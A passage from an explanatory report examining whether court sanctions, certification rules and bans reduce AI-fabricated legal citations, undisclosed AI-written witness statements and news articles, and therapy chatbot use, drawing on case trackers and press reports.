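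The fall may also partly reflect delays in adding cases to the database. It had grown to 2,334 cases by late November, and if the quarterly figures cover all of them, about 944 date from before 2026. The database held only about 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin would have added more than 230 older ones since then. If late additions raise the third-quarter figure by 23%, it will match the first quarter's current total. A separate British tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), was still growing quickly in the autumn, from 76 confirmed or suspected cases on September 3 to 100 by October 28.

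Comparing lawyers with self-represented litigants is a rough test of whether fines work, because better tools should help both groups, while fines should mainly affect lawyers. In October 2025, lawyers accounted for 42% of the American cases in Pfefferkorn's copy of the database. Their share of the cases added over the following year was about 39%, based on a comparison of her figures with Vaquill's. This small drop provides little evidence that fines have strongly affected lawyers. But if lawyers took up AI faster than other litigants, fines could have prevented many errors without changing lawyers' share much.

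Five lawyers appeared more than once in Pfefferkorn's sample, accounting for 12 of the 114 cases. One appeared four times within 30 days, so he may have filed some of the documents before any court had reacted. Most of the lawyers who appeared only once had little time to offend again before the sample ended.

Some lawyers repeated the mistake after a warning. Scientific American reports that in April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised to stop and then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence." In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a federal judge in Colorado fined a lawyer and his firm $3,000 in July 2025 and another $5,000 in May 2026, according to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026). The second fine was for attributing a real decision to the wrong court, and the judge doubted that human error alone was to blame. Penalties therefore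 don't stop everyone, but we can't tell from these cases how many other lawyers they did stop.

**Larger penalties.** A New York judge wrote in April 2025 that sanctions tended to range from $1,500 to $5,000. By December, some courts were imposing far more. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention. *Couvrette* came close to testing this, but lawyers were getting better tools in the same months, which makes the effect of the penalty hard to isolate. A clearer test would compare similar courts that raised their penalties at different times.

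Penalties may also lead lawyers to remove the most obvious signs of an error without correcting it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who admitted using AI to revise a brief without checking the citations. The lawyer's corrected version removed the quotation marks around the invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases. If others do the same, the number of recorded fabrications could fall while misrepresentations, which take longer to find, become more common.

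Researchers could test whether certification rules reduce false citations by comparing filings in courts that require a certificate, such as Florida's, with filings in courts that don't. They would have to check a sample of filings themselves instead of counting sanctions, because a court that adopts a rule may also start looking harder for false citations.

The Ninth Circuit tried a narrower version in *Lnu v. Blanche* and ordered the firm it sanctioned to certify its AI use and citation checks for two years. This at least puts the extra scrutiny on lawyers already known to have filed false citations.

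### Do people obey bans?

People who break a ban have a reason to hide it, so recorded violations may be a poor measure of how many people comply. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments in England and Wales and found at least 25 cases from 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a mother into a victim's statement that would "make a judge or reader weep." The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way.

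New South Wales bans AI-written witness statements, but judges can rarely detect them, so a low number of recorded violations would not prove that the ban works. Even in the supervised Middlebury essay trial, the researchers couldn't tell how many students had broken the ban on AI.

The 2025 study of American newspapers described earlier used Pangram to estimate that about 9% of new articles were at least partly AI-generated. The researchers read 100 of the flagged articles, and only five disclosed the use of AI. This is strong evidence that newspapers rarely tell readers about AI use, but not that reporters are breaking rules, because some newspapers allow AI and others have no policy. To measure compliance, a study would have to compare each article with its newspaper's policy.

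The effect of firing reporters is just as hard to measure. Axios notes that some months after Ars Technica fired Benj Edwards over invented quotations, The New York Times found several false or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and reality. But the author may well have finished the book before the firing.

Bans on products have had more visible effects, because anyone can see what a company offers. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that some therapy apps had blocked users in states with bans, while others were waiting for the law to become clearer. Ash, a therapy chatbot, turned away people in Illinois and urged them to write to their legislators. Earkick, another app, stopped calling its chatbot an "AI counselor" and began calling it a chatbot for self-care, which it could do without changing how the chatbot talked to users.

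It is also unclear what people in Illinois did when they lost access to Ash. Some may have found a therapist, and others may have asked ChatGPT, which the state's law does not clearly cover. Comparing Illinois with a neighboring state before and after the ban could show whether people switched to general chatbots, but researchers would need the companies' usage records.
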